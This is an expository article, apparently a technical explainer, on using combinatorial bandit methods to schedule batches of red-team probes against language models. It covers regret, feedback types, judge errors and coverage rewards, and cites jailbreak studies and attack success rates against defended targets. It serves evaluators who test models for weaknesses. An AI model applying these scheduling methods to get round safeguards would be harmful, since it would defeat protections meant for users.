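# Choosing batches of red-team probes with combinatorial bandits and approximate selection

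## The problem: many probes, few runs

Red-teaming a language model means trying to make it misbehave, so that its developers learn of a weakness before anyone exploits it. The word comes from Cold War military exercises in the United States, which gave the enemy side the colour red and the home side blue. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, an explainer from a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, traces how security professionals adopted the term for staged break-ins and AI developers then took it from them. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, covers any "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which is wide enough to include attempts to steal a model. In practice the term often refers only to sending a chatbot prompts that get round its restrictions. This narrower activity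 is easy to track, because an evaluator can store a prompt, run it again next month and compare the results.

The evaluator stores a set of *probes*, each of which is one adversarial test prompt or one fixed way of producing such prompts. The evaluator sends a probe to the *target*, the model or system under test, and a *judge* decides whether the response is a *failure*. The judge may be a person, a trained classifier or another language model. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) automated this loop. One language model wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. Half a million questions produced 18,444 failures, a rate of 3.7%. The classifier could raise false alarms and could also miss failures. A second check can remove the false alarms, but failures that the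 judge misses are not recorded.

Perez and colleagues also trained the question-writing model to provoke as many failures as it could. One version drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, over ten times the original rate, but 78% of its questions contained the same word, so most of those failures were probably similar. To count the different ways a target can fail, an evaluator therefore needs to group failures into *failure types*, each made up of failures that the evaluator counts as the same weakness.

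### The cost of running everything

With unlimited runs, an evaluator could try every probe against every target. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) shows how many runs that can take. Its *library*, the fixed set of probes from which the evaluator draws, holds 30 published attack methods. Its experiments cover three targets without added defences, and one of them, GPT-5.2, behind each of three defences. With six settings, there are 180 combinations of attack and setting for every harmful request in the test set. Testing well-defended targets also takes more tokens. When the evaluator tried attacks in order of their past success and stopped after at most five attempts, the attacks used an average of 3,535 tokens per request on undefended GPT-5.2 and 13,321 behind Llama Guard, a model that screens inputs and outputs.

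Old results from another setting are of limited help. With Llama Guard in place, the attack with the best historical record fell out of the top ten, and the attack that had ranked seventh rose to first. The defence looks like the main cause, although the historical record also came from a different set of harmful requests. The two sets were about equally hard on the undefended target, where the distance between their difficulty distributions was 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama Guard, the distance was 0.63.

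The same probe can also fail on one run and succeed on the next, because a language model normally draws each piece of its response from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how much these draws vary. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, across four temperatures and five random seeds. Between 18% and 28% of the requests, depending on the model, received different verdicts on different runs. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the verdict from repeated runs 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Some of this instability comes from the judge rather than the target, since two judges agreed on only 89.1% of the responses they both labelled. All four models are small (7 to 12 billion parameters), and the rates could be quite different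 on a frontier model.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) treats each run as an independent toss of a biased coin, with a separate failure probability for each combination of model, prompt and temperature. In calibration tests with 100 runs per prompt at each temperature, the average failure rate was about 7.6% at temperature 1, 6.8% at 0.7 and 5.5% at 0, so failures still occurred at the lowest temperature.

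How many tosses does it take to learn the bias of one coin? *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) derives a standard answer from Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average of random draws can stray from its true mean. With probability at least 95%, the failure rate over $n$ runs lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

of the true failure probability. Twenty runs give a margin of about 0.30 and a hundred runs about 0.14. A margin of 0.05 takes 738 runs. (The bound covers the worst case, and probabilities close to 0 or 1 need fewer.) At 738 runs for each of the 180 combinations above, the evaluator would need 132,840 runs for a single harmful request.

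Much of that effort would go to probes that rarely produce a failure. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, collected 824 trials of an AI agent on 70 airline customer-service tasks. These are ordinary tasks, not attacks, but the same reasoning applies to probes. The agent never failed on 24 of the tasks, so splitting the runs evenly would put about a third of them on tasks that reveal no failures. This waste recurs because developers want a new evaluation after every change to the model, its prompt or its policies.

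Permanently dropping those 24 tasks would be a mistake, though, because each had only 6 to 17 trials. If the agent fails a task one time in ten, there is a 53% chance of seeing no failures in 6 trials, and still a 17% chance in 17.

### Learning while choosing

So the evaluator has to decide what to run next from a few noisy verdicts. This is a *multi-armed bandit* problem. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the name to "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts and must choose where to put each coin. The original motive was medical, as William Thompson asked in 1933 which of several treatments a doctor should give the next patient. In 1952 Herbert Robbins stated the problem in the form that most later work uses, where each option, or *arm*,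 has a fixed but unknown reward distribution and each use of it yields an independent draw. In red-teaming the arms are probes, and the evaluator collects a reward when the target fails.

Every choice in a bandit problem involves a trade-off between *exploration* and *exploitation*. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) defines exploration as trying uncertain actions and exploitation as choosing actions with a high expected reward. The evaluator faces this trade-off because it sees a verdict only for the probes it runs.

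Take two probes, A and B. A exposes a failure with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, but the evaluator doesn't know this. It runs one probe per round for 1,000 rounds. Always running A would expose 600 failures on average, and alternating between the two would expose 500. The shortfall of 100 is the *regret*: the total reward lost against always making the best choice. If $\mu_j$ is the average reward of probe $j$, $\mu^*$ the highest of these averages, and $N_j$ the number of times the evaluator runs probe $j$ in $T$ rounds, then

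$$\text{regret} = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_j N_j \mu_j\right] = \sum_j (\mu^* - \mu_j)\,\mathbb{E}[N_j].$$

The difference $\mu^* - \mu_j$ is the *gap* of probe $j$. Probe B has a gap of 0.2, and alternation runs it 500 times, which gives the total of 100. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this total pseudo-regret because it compares the evaluator's results with those of the probe that is best on average, rather than the probe that happened to do best in the actual runs.

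An evaluator that runs each probe once and then always runs the one with the higher failure rate so far can get stuck on the worse probe. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, A's first run exposes nothing and B's first run exposes a failure. A's observed rate is then 0. B's can fall but never reach 0, so the evaluator runs B for all of the remaining 998 rounds and exposes about 200 fewer failures than it would have by running A. Because the evaluator never goes back to A, the loss grows in proportion to $T$.

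A more patient evaluator might run each probe 50 times and then commit to the one that found more failures. On average, the 50 runs of B find 10 fewer failures than 50 runs of A would. The chance of committing to the wrong probe is about 2%, which adds roughly 4 missed failures on average, so the regret is about 14, down from 100. But 50 runs happened to suit these two probes. If the probabilities had been 0.51 and 0.49, the evaluator would have picked the worse probe about 42% of the time. The right length for the trial depends on the gap between the probabilities, which the evaluator is trying to discover.

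Better rules keep exploring, but less and less often. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that one such rule, which adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate, keeps regret below a constant times the logarithm of $T$, plus another constant. For A and B, with the rule tuned as favourably as the theorem permits, the bound is about 163 after 1,000 rounds and 262 after 100,000. Blind alternation has regrets of 100 and 10,000 respectively. The guarantee is therefore much better than alternation over 100,000 rounds, but worse for an evaluator with only a thousand runs. The rule may still do far better in practice than its guarantee.

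### A library of four probes

Evaluators usually run many probes in parallel instead of waiting for each verdict. A *batch* is the set of probes run in one *round*, and the evaluator chooses the whole batch before seeing any of its results. The library contains $L$ probes, each batch contains at most $K$ of them, and there are $T$ rounds. The *budget*, the total number of probe runs allowed, is $K$ times $T$. Regret is now the total reward lost over $T$ rounds compared with always running the best batch.

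There are $M$ failure types, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that one run of probe $j$ exposes type $i$. A small library with $L = 4$, $K = 2$ and $M = 2$ is enough to show most of what can happen:

| Probe | Chance of exposing type 1 | Chance of exposing type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| P2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| P3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P4 | 0.85 | 0 |

Type 1 might be the disclosure of private data and type 2 the giving of dangerous instructions. Both have weight 1, so the evaluator values exposing them equally, and exposing the same type twice in one batch adds nothing. P1 and P4 are specialists in type 1, and P2 is a specialist in type 2. P3 is a generalist, and no other probe has a higher total across the two columns. Four probes make six possible pairs, and anyone who can see the table can work out that P1 and P2 are the best pair.

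The evaluator cannot see the table. It has to estimate the $p_{ij}$ from verdicts, and its choice of batch determines which entries it learns about. With only six pairs, it could treat each pair as a single arm and apply ordinary bandit theory unchanged. But a library of 30 probes has about 30 million different batches of ten, and most of them would never get even one run. For a library that large, the evaluator has to use what it learns about P1 in one batch to judge every other batch that contains P1.

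Even with the full table, finding the best batch can still be impractical, because a library of 300 probes has about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ batches of ten, too many to check one by one. The evaluator has to use a *selection routine*, an algorithm that turns estimated probabilities into a good batch but perhaps not the best one. This is a problem for the definition of regret, which compares the evaluator's performance with that of a best batch it may have no practical way to find.

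Having many probes is a problem because the value of a batch is not the sum of the values of its probes. If it were, the evaluator could score each probe separately and take the top $K$. But probes overlap. P4 exposes a failure 85% of the time on its own, yet it adds very little to a batch that already contains P1, because P1 will usually have exposed type 1 anyway. Overlap also changes which estimates matter. If the evaluator's estimate of P4's chance of exposing type 1 is off by 0.1, its estimate of P4's value alone is also off by 0.1, but its estimate of what P4 adds to P1 is off by only 0.01.

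## What the evaluator observes, and when

The evaluator's estimates depend on the feedback it gets from each batch. Suppose it runs three probes from the small library in the order P3, P1, P2. The target responds harmlessly to P3 and fails on both P1 and P2. The evaluator could receive this result in three forms:

| Feedback | What the evaluator receives |
|---|---|
| Per-probe | P3 harmless, P1 failure, P2 failure |
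| Total only | 2 failures |
| Cascading | P3 harmless, P1 failure |

*Per-probe feedback*, known in bandit theory as semi-bandit feedback, is a separate verdict for each probe in the batch. It is readily available in red-teaming because the judge already reads each response. The judge can also record the failure type, which the evaluator needs in order to estimate each $p_{ij}$.

*Total-only feedback* is a single number for the whole batch. For example, a developer might run the probes privately and release only the total. The evaluator can't tell from a total of 2 that P3 was the probe that found nothing.

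*Cascading feedback* consists of the verdicts up to and including the first failure. The evaluator gets it by trying the probes one at a time and stopping when one makes the model fail, so P2 never runs in this example.

### The cost of seeing only a total

Suppose for now that a batch is worth the expected number of failures it produces, so the values of its probes add up. Audibert, Bubeck and Lugosi (2012), in *Regret in Online Combinatorial Optimization*, proved that with per-probe feedback the best achievable worst-case regret grows as $\sqrt{KLT}$, even if an adversary picks the outcomes of every round. Kveton, Ashkan and colleagues (2015), in *Tight Regret Bounds for Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, found the same rate, to within a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$, for probes with fixed failure probabilities. If the evaluator sees only each batch's total, and outcomes within a batch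 are independent, the rate rises by a factor of $\sqrt{K}$ to $K\sqrt{LT}$.

The extra $\sqrt{K}$ comes from noise. If a library has ten attack families with three probes each, and every batch must contain one probe from each family, then per-probe feedback gives the evaluator ten separate three-armed bandit problems. An ordinary bandit problem with $n$ arms has worst-case regret of order $\sqrt{nT}$, so the ten together have regret of order $10\sqrt{3T}$, which equals $\sqrt{KLT}$ for $K = 10$ and $L = 30$.

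If the evaluator sees only the total and not the separate verdicts, the randomness of the other nine families makes it harder to learn about any one family. A single verdict has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, but the sum of ten independent verdicts can have a standard deviation of about 1.6, which is $\sqrt{10}$ times as large. Worst-case regret grows in proportion to the noise, so it increases by the same factor.

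The regret achievable from observing only totals depends on whether the outcomes are independent. Audibert and colleagues conjectured that the best rate was $K\sqrt{LT}$ in general. *Tight Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization* (Cohen, Hazan and Koren, 2017) disproved this using a problem built like the ten families, with outcomes that rise and fall together. The sum of ten verdicts that all move together has a standard deviation of up to 5, ten times that of one verdict, and the regret grows as $K^{3/2}\sqrt{LT}$. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandit Combinatorial Optimization* (Ito, Hatano and colleagues, 2019) then showed that an algorithm can achieve the conjectured rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the outcomes are independent.

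| Feedback | Growth of regret | With $L = 30$, $K = 10$, $T = 1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Per-probe | $\sqrt{KLT}$ | 548 |
| Total, independent outcomes | $K\sqrt{LT}$ | 1,732 |
| Total, correlated outcomes | $K^{3/2}\sqrt{LT}$ | 5,477 |

The rates leave out constants and logarithms, so the ratios between these numbers are more informative than the numbers themselves. For comparison, the evaluator makes 10,000 runs in this example. Red-teaming outcomes could be correlated if the judge were stricter on some days than on others, or if the target's operator kept switching a filter on and off.

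An evaluator who sees only batch totals can learn about single probes by running overlapping batches. *Top-k Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2019) gives a systematic way to do this, and its simplest interesting case fits the four-probe library. Suppose each total counts the failure types that each probe exposes, including repeats, and P1 to P4 contribute 0.9, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.85 on average. The evaluator runs all six pairs many times and averages the totals. The three pairs with P1 have expected totals of 1.7, 1.9 and 1.75, which add up to 5.35. The three without P1 add up to 5.30, and the whole library adds up to 3.55. In the sum 3.55 + 5.35 − 5.30 = 3.60, the other three probes cancel out and P1 counts four times, so P1's value is 3.60 / 4 = 0.9. The cancellation requires each expected total to be the sum of its probes' values. If the total counted distinct failure types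 instead, P1 and P4 together could never score more than 1, and this calculation would give wrong values.

### Stopping at the first failure

Cascading feedback was first a model of web search, in which a user reads down a list of results and clicks on the first attractive one. Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues (2015), in *Cascading Bandits*, turned it into a bandit problem. The reward for a round is 1 if any item on the list succeeds and 0 otherwise. If $p_i$ is the success probability of the item in position $i$ and the items succeed independently, the chance of observing the item in position $k$ is

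$$\prod_{i=1}^{k-1} (1 - p_i).$$

The order of the list therefore affects what the evaluator learns but not the reward. The evaluator sees a verdict on P2 in only 10% of rounds if P1 comes first, and a verdict on P1 in 20% of rounds if P2 comes first. Either way, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98. *Combinatorial Cascading Bandits* (Kveton, Wen and colleagues, 2015) extended the model to lists that must satisfy other constraints, such as at most one probe from each attack family.

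The missing verdicts are less harmful than they might seem, because a bad probe can lower the reward only in rounds where the evaluator reaches it, and in those rounds the evaluator gets a verdict on it. If P1 has already produced a failure, the reward for that round is 1 whichever probe is second.

As the list gets longer, the evaluator has more good probes to identify but also tends to see more verdicts. Vial, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Minimax Regret for Cascading Bandits* that these two effects cancel in the worst case, so the best achievable regret grows as $\sqrt{LT}$, up to logarithms, whatever the list length $K$.

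The evaluator gets this rate only if its margins for uncertainty account for variance. An evaluator should expect low success probabilities from a well-defended target, and the hardest problems have probabilities below $1/K$. In these problems, the evaluator runs the whole list in most rounds, and nearly every verdict is "harmless". Such verdicts vary little, but margins based on Hoeffding's inequality are as wide as if they had the variance of a fair coin. The evaluator then keeps trying poor probes for too long, and Vial and colleagues show that its regret can grow as $\sqrt{LKT}$. In an ordinary bandit problem, switching to margins that account for variance improves only the constants.

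Stopping early also saves money, since the pair P1 and P2 takes 1.1 runs per round on average with P1 first, compared with 2 for the full batch. But it can make the evaluator miss some types of failure. With P1 first, P2 runs in only a tenth of rounds and works in 80% of those, so the evaluator exposes type 2 in 8% of rounds. Running both probes every time would expose it in 80%. Cascading feedback suits an evaluator who wants to know whether a target can be broken at all, and the full batch is better for surveying the target's weaknesses.

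### Waiting for results

Because the evaluator fixes each batch in advance, larger batches leave it fewer chances to react on the same budget. In the per-probe rate $\sqrt{KLT}$, though, $K$ and $T$ appear only as their product, which is the budget. The rate for 10,000 runs is the same for 1,000 rounds of ten as for 500 rounds of twenty. (The benchmark does change, because with twenty places to fill even the best batch has to include weaker probes.)

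There is a cost to waiting, but it is small for moderate batches. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits with Linear Payoff Functions* (2021) models a recommender system that updates only after every $k$ recommendations as a bandit with batches of size $k$. The expected reward of each option is a linear function of $d$ known features. Unless the budget is tiny, no algorithm can guarantee regret of a lower order than

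$$d\sqrt{kT} + dk.$$

For a fixed budget of $kT$ runs, the term $d\sqrt{kT}$ is the same for every batch size. The term $dk$ comes from choosing $k$ options at once, and it is the smaller of the two as long as $k$ is below the square root of the budget. With 10,000 runs, $k$ must be below 100.

Human review can be slow, so the evaluator may want to update only a few times. Research on *batched bandits* studies how few updates are enough. Suppose the evaluator has two probes and a budget of $N$ runs, divided into stages, and updates only between stages. It begins by splitting its runs evenly between the probes, which can miss up to about $t_1$ failures if the first stage lasts $t_1$ runs. Its estimates are then accurate to about $1/\sqrt{t_1}$, so it can drop the worse probe if the gap between their failure rates is larger than that. If the gap is smaller, continuing until run $t_2$ misses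 at most about $t_2/\sqrt{t_1}$ failures. Continuing until run $t_3$ then misses at most about $t_3/\sqrt{t_2}$, and so on.

The best schedule makes all these costs equal. For 10,000 runs in three stages, the evaluator updates after about 193 runs and again after about 2,680, and each stage costs at most about 193. In general, $M$ stages give regret of order

$$N^{1/(2 - 2^{1-M})}.$$

| Stages | Order of regret for $N = 10{,}000$ |
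|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 464 |
| 3 | 193 |
| 4 | 136 |
| No limit | 100 |

Perchet and co-authors proved a guarantee of this form for two arms, and Gao and co-authors extended it to more arms. The number of stages needed to match the unrestricted rate grows only as $\log\log N$. Regret that is logarithmic in $N$ for a fixed gap requires more stages, on the order of $\log N$, each a constant factor longer than the one before.

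An evaluator with 1,000 rounds thus has far more opportunities to update than it needs. It could let human reviewers work through hundreds of rounds at a time if the early stages are short. These results concern regret. But batch size can matter more in active search, where the evaluator wants to collect as many new failures as it can.

### Mistakes by the judge

So far every verdict has been correct. Suppose instead that the judge misses a share $m$ of failures and flags a share $f$ of harmless responses. A probe with true failure probability $p$ then has an observed failure rate of

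$$q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f = f + p(1 - m - f).$$

If $m$ and $f$ are the same for every probe and add up to less than 1, then $q$ rises with $p$, and the probes keep their order. The errors only shrink the gaps between them. With $m = 0.2$ and $f = 0.1$, every gap falls to 70% of its true size, and the evaluator needs about twice as many runs to detect a given gap.

Error rates that differ between probes are much worse. Suppose one probe tends to draw long, careful refusals, which a classifier sometimes mistakes for harmful answers, so that $p = 0.05$, $f = 0.10$ and $m = 0$. Its observed rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145, which ranks it above a probe with $p = 0.10$ and no judge errors. More runs only make the evaluator more certain of the 0.145. If the evaluator runs the first probe 10,000 times instead of the second, it exposes 500 fewer real failures on average but records 450 more.

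Adaptive selection makes this worse because it favors the probes with the highest observed rates, and in a large library some of those will rank high because of the judge's errors. Missed failures are also a problem, because a probe with $p = 0.10$ and $m = 0.6$ has an observed rate of only 0.04. The evaluator soon runs it less often and has little chance of discovering the mistake. The 89.1% agreement between Larsen's two judges is low enough to allow errors of this size, but it doesn't show how they are spread across probes.

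Could a more robust algorithm solve the problem? Xu and Li (2021), in *Simple Combinatorial Algorithms for Combinatorial Bandits*, study what happens when an adversary falsifies some of the feedback. In each round the adversary sees the true outcome of every probe in the library and may change any of them before the evaluator looks. The round's corruption is the sum of the $K$ largest changes, and $C$ is the total over all rounds. Their algorithm has regret of at most order

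$$C + \frac{K^2 L}{\Delta_{\min}} \log^2 T,$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero gap. The damage from falsified feedback is therefore at most proportional to the amount of it. For bandits that run one probe at a time, an earlier algorithm of similar design had a bound that multiplied $C$ by the number of arms.

The algorithm gets its robustness by changing its mind slowly. It works in long stages, updates its estimates only at the end of each, and never lets its estimate of a gap fall by more than half from one stage to the next. A burst of false verdicts can make a bad probe look good, but it can't commit the evaluator to that probe for very long, because each stage lasts at most about four times as long as the previous one. (Working in stages also means that the algorithm rarely has to solve the selection problem.)

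This suits a temporary fault. If a classifier returns 100 wrong verdicts before someone repairs it, $C$ stays at about 100 afterwards. With a steady bias, $C$ keeps growing. The probe with $f = 0.10$ has a false alarm in 9.5% of its runs, so $C$ grows by about 0.095 per round and reaches 950 after 10,000 rounds. The guarantee still holds, but it allows a loss proportional to $T$, which is no better than a naive evaluator's.

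Other work measures regret in the altered outcomes, counting them as the real ones. Li, Schneider and colleagues (2026) do this in *Efficient Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Contextual Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, and treat corruption that grows in proportion to $T$ as the fully adversarial case. Their algorithm still has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ there, up to logarithms. For an evaluator with a biased judge, that would guarantee collecting nearly as many *flags* as possible, which is the wrong goal. *Multi-Play Combinatorial Semi-Bandit Problem* (2025) relates the two measures by showing that regret in the unaltered outcomes exceeds regret in the altered ones by at most a multiple of $C$. With a steady bias, that multiple of $C$ again grows with $T$.

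Other assumptions don't fit red-teaming either. Xu and Li's corruption result requires that a batch's reward be the sum of its probes' rewards and that the selection routine always find the best batch. Their separate result for approximate routines assumes that nobody has tampered with the feedback. The constants are also so large that, for 30 probes in batches of ten, the first stage of the published algorithm would last more than six million rounds.

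The remedy for a biased judge is to check its verdicts against those of a more reliable judge, separately for each probe. Suppose each of the two probes above has had 1,000 runs. The first has about 145 flags, of which 50 are real failures, and the second has 100 flags, all of them real. A careful reviewer who reads 50 flagged responses from each will confirm about 17 of the first probe's and all 50 of the second's. By the same Hoeffding bound, each confirmed share is accurate to within about 0.19. If the flag rates are accurate, the first probe's true failure rate is at most slightly below 0.08 and the second's is at least slightly above 0.08, so the review is just enough to rank them correctly.

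Pooling the audits would not work. Across both probes, 150 of the 245 flags are real, or 61%. Applying that share to each probe gives estimates of 0.089 and 0.061, so the weaker probe still has the higher estimate.

Missed failures take more work to find because the reviewer has to read responses that the judge passed as harmless. If $p = 0.05$, $m = 0.3$ and $f = 0$, only about 1.6% of those responses are failures.

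## What a batch is worth

Even an evaluator who knows every failure probability needs a *batch reward* to choose a batch. This is a formula that turns the failure probabilities of the probes in a batch into one number. Four reasonable formulas each give the highest reward to a different pair from the small library.

The additive count is the expected number of failures, repeats included. For a batch $A$ it is

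$$\sum_{j \in A} \sum_i p_{ij}.$$

A response that exposes both types counts twice. An evaluator who only wants to know whether anything breaks the target would use the chance of at least one failure,

$$1 - \prod_{j \in A} (1 - p_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the chance that probe $j$ exposes a failure of any type. To survey the target's weaknesses, the evaluator would use the *coverage reward*, which is the expected weighted number of distinct failure types that the batch exposes:

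$$\sum_i w_i \left(1 - \prod_{j \in A} (1 - p_{ij})\right).$$

The weight $w_i$ is the importance of type $i$. Merlis and Mannor (2019) study this reward under the name probabilistic maximum coverage in *Batch-Size Independent Regret Bounds for the Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*. The reward is calculated separately each round, so a batch gets full credit for exposing a type even if earlier batches have already exposed it.

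A developer who has to decide whether to release a model may care most about the single worst response. If $X_j$ is the severity of the response to probe $j$, on a scale from 0 for harmless to 1, the expected worst severity is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{j \in A} X_j\right].$$

Comparing all four on the library requires two more assumptions. The first is that P3's two types occur independently, so $p_3$ = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The second is that type 1 has severity 0.5 and type 2 has severity 1.

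| Pair | Additive count | At least one failure | Coverage | Worst severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2 | 1.70 | 0.980 | **1.700** | 0.890 |
| P1, P3 | **1.90** | 0.975 | 1.450 | 0.738 |
| P1, P4 | 1.75 | **0.985** | 0.985 | 0.493 |
| P2, P3 | 1.80 | 0.950 | 1.400 | **0.925** |
| P2, P4 | 1.65 | 0.970 | 1.650 | 0.885 |
| P3, P4 | 1.85 | 0.963 | 1.425 | 0.731 |

P1 and P3 are the best pair by count, but they cover only 1.45 types on average, while P1 and P2 would cover 1.7. P1 and P4 produce 1.75 failures but cover only 0.985 types. They have the best chance of producing at least one failure, but that chance is between 0.95 and 0.985 for all six pairs, so by that measure it hardly matters which pair the evaluator runs.

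The best pair also depends on how strong the target's defences are. Merlis and Mannor point out that coverage is approximately additive when the probabilities are small, since rare failures seldom coincide. If a new defence multiplied every probability in the library by the same factor $c$, P1 and P2 would cover $1.7c$ types, and P1 and P3 would cover $1.9c - 0.45c^2$. P1 and P3 become the better pair once $c$ falls below 4/9. The evaluator should therefore avoid overlap when the target is weak, but can mostly choose the probes with the highest totals when it is strong.

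False alarms are a particular problem for the at-least-one reward. If a judge independently flags 10% of harmless responses, it has a 65% chance of flagging at least one of ten. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B with no attack applied. With one response per request, neither a keyword filter nor a Qwen3-30B judge found any failures. With 100 responses per request, the filter found at least one failure for every request, and the Qwen3 judge found at least one for half of them. The filter counts as a failure any response that contains no listed refusal phrase, and some of the responses were incoherent or off topic.

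There are also compromises between the count and coverage. A developer may need several examples of a weakness to diagnose it, but not hundreds. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, describe a system that searches for a model's errors on ordinary tasks, and they suggest giving credit for up to $m$ failures of each type:

$$\sum_k \min(n_k, m),$$

where $n_k$ is the number of failures of type $k$. With $m = 1$ this is the number of distinct types, and with no cap it is the plain count.

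### When sorting is enough

With one failure type and independent probes, the best batch is the $K$ probes with the highest failure probabilities $p_j$. The chance that a batch exposes nothing is the product of $1 - p_j$ over its probes, and replacing any probe with one that has a higher $p_j$ makes this product smaller. The same argument works for the at-least-one reward with any number of types, because that reward ignores a failure's type.

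For coverage with two types, sorting probes by their totals no longer gives the best batch. P3 and P1 have the highest totals in the library, but together they get only 85% of the best pair's coverage. Scoring each probe differently wouldn't solve the problem either. P3 is the best single probe but isn't in the best pair, so no single ranking gives the best batch at both sizes.

Dependence between probes causes the same difficulty even when there is only one type of failure. Suppose probes A and B each expose a failure in half of all rounds, always the same rounds, and probe C exposes one in 40% of rounds, independently of the others. Sorting by individual rate picks A and B, which together expose a failure in 50% of rounds, while A and C would expose one in 70%.

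### Diminishing returns

Coverage has a property that makes these harder cases manageable. A batch reward $f$ is *submodular* if a probe adds no more to a larger batch than to a smaller one inside it. In symbols,

$$f(A \cup \{j\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{j\}) - f(B)$$

whenever $A$ is contained in $B$ and $j$ is in neither. *Counterexample to a conjecture on the pairwise independent correlation gap using AI* (2026) gives an equivalent condition, which is that $f(S) + f(T) \ge f(S \cup T) + f(S \cap T)$ for any two batches $S$ and $T$. For two batches with no probes in common, this means that merging them can never be worth more than the sum of their separate values.

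The proof for coverage takes a few lines. A new probe $j$ gains type $i$ for the batch only if $j$ exposes it and no probe already in $A$ does. Adding $j$ therefore raises the reward by

$$\sum_i w_i\, p_{ij} \prod_{k \in A} (1 - p_{ik}).$$

Moving from $A$ to a larger batch $B$ multiplies each term by extra factors of the form $1 - p_{ik}$, none of which exceeds 1. The weights are nonnegative, so no term can grow. The gain is also never negative, so the reward is *monotone*, meaning that adding a probe never lowers it.

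In the library, P4 adds 0.85 to an empty batch, 0.425 to a batch with only P3, 0.085 to one with only P1, and 0.0425 to one with both P1 and P3. It adds the full 0.85 to a batch with only P2, because P2 and P4 expose different types.

Submodularity holds even without the product formula used in this proof. For any fixed set of verdicts, a probe adds a type only if no other probe in the batch has exposed it, so the number of distinct types has diminishing returns. Averaging over the possible verdicts preserves diminishing returns, whether or not the probes are independent. Greedy selection, which builds a batch one probe at a time, relies on submodularity for its guarantee.

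Some sensible rewards are not submodular. Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out flukes and counts a type only if two probes in the batch expose it. P4 then adds nothing to an empty batch but 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765 to a batch containing P1. The capped count with $m = 2$ also rewards a second example, but it is submodular because it rewards the first one too.

### Probes that succeed and fail together

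The product formulas are correct only if the probes' outcomes are independent. Two probes that each expose a type half the time cover it with probability 0.75 if they are independent. If their failures always coincide, the probability is 0.5, and if they never coincide it is 1. (Coverage needs independence only between probes. P3's two types can coincide as often as they like, because the expected number of types is a sum over types.)

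The formula gives too low a value when failures coincide less often than they would under independence, but this error is bounded. According to *Dimension Dependent Correlation Gap Bounds under Restricted Independence* (2026), no form of dependence can raise the expected value of a monotone submodular function to more than $e/(e-1)$ (about 1.58) times its value under independence. For example, ten probes with $p = 0.1$ whose failures never coincide expose the type with probability 1, but the formula gives 0.65.

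No such constant limits how far the formula can overestimate. If the failures of those ten probes always coincide, the batch is effectively one probe and exposes the type in only 10% of rounds, but the formula still gives 0.65.

Data from red-teaming suggest that overestimates are the more likely error. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested PAIR, an attack in which a second language model revises a request over several rounds. They tried three templates for it on 100 harmful requests and reported the success rate of each template and the share of requests on which at least one succeeded. Combining the three separate rates with the product formula predicts a higher share every time:

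| Target | Rounds of revision | Predicted by the formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 49% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 79% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 93% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 68% | 66% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | 92% | 88% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 96% | 93% |

With 100 requests, any one of these differences could be due to chance, but all six have the same sign. The differences also look larger when we count the requests for which every template failed. After three rounds on Mistral-7B there were 12 such requests, while the formula predicts between 6 and 7.

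The error is much larger for near-duplicates. Maple and his co-authors also tested an attack called bijection learning on Mistral-7B, with settings that fall into groups of six. Within a group, only the number of examples shown to the target varies. For one group, the formula predicts that at least one setting succeeds on 61% of requests, but the observed share was 42%. For the group with the highest success rates, it predicts that all six settings fail on 0.1 out of 100 requests, but they all failed on five.

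Differences in difficulty between requests can explain this pattern, because a request that defeats one setting will probably defeat a similar one. Suppose half of all requests never produce a failure and the other half do so 20% of the time. The average is 10%, so the formula predicts at least one failure in 20 attempts for 88% of requests, but the true figure is 49%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) includes such unbreakable requests in its model. If they make up a share $\pi$ of the test set, the success rate levels off at $1 - \pi$ as the evaluator makes more attempts.

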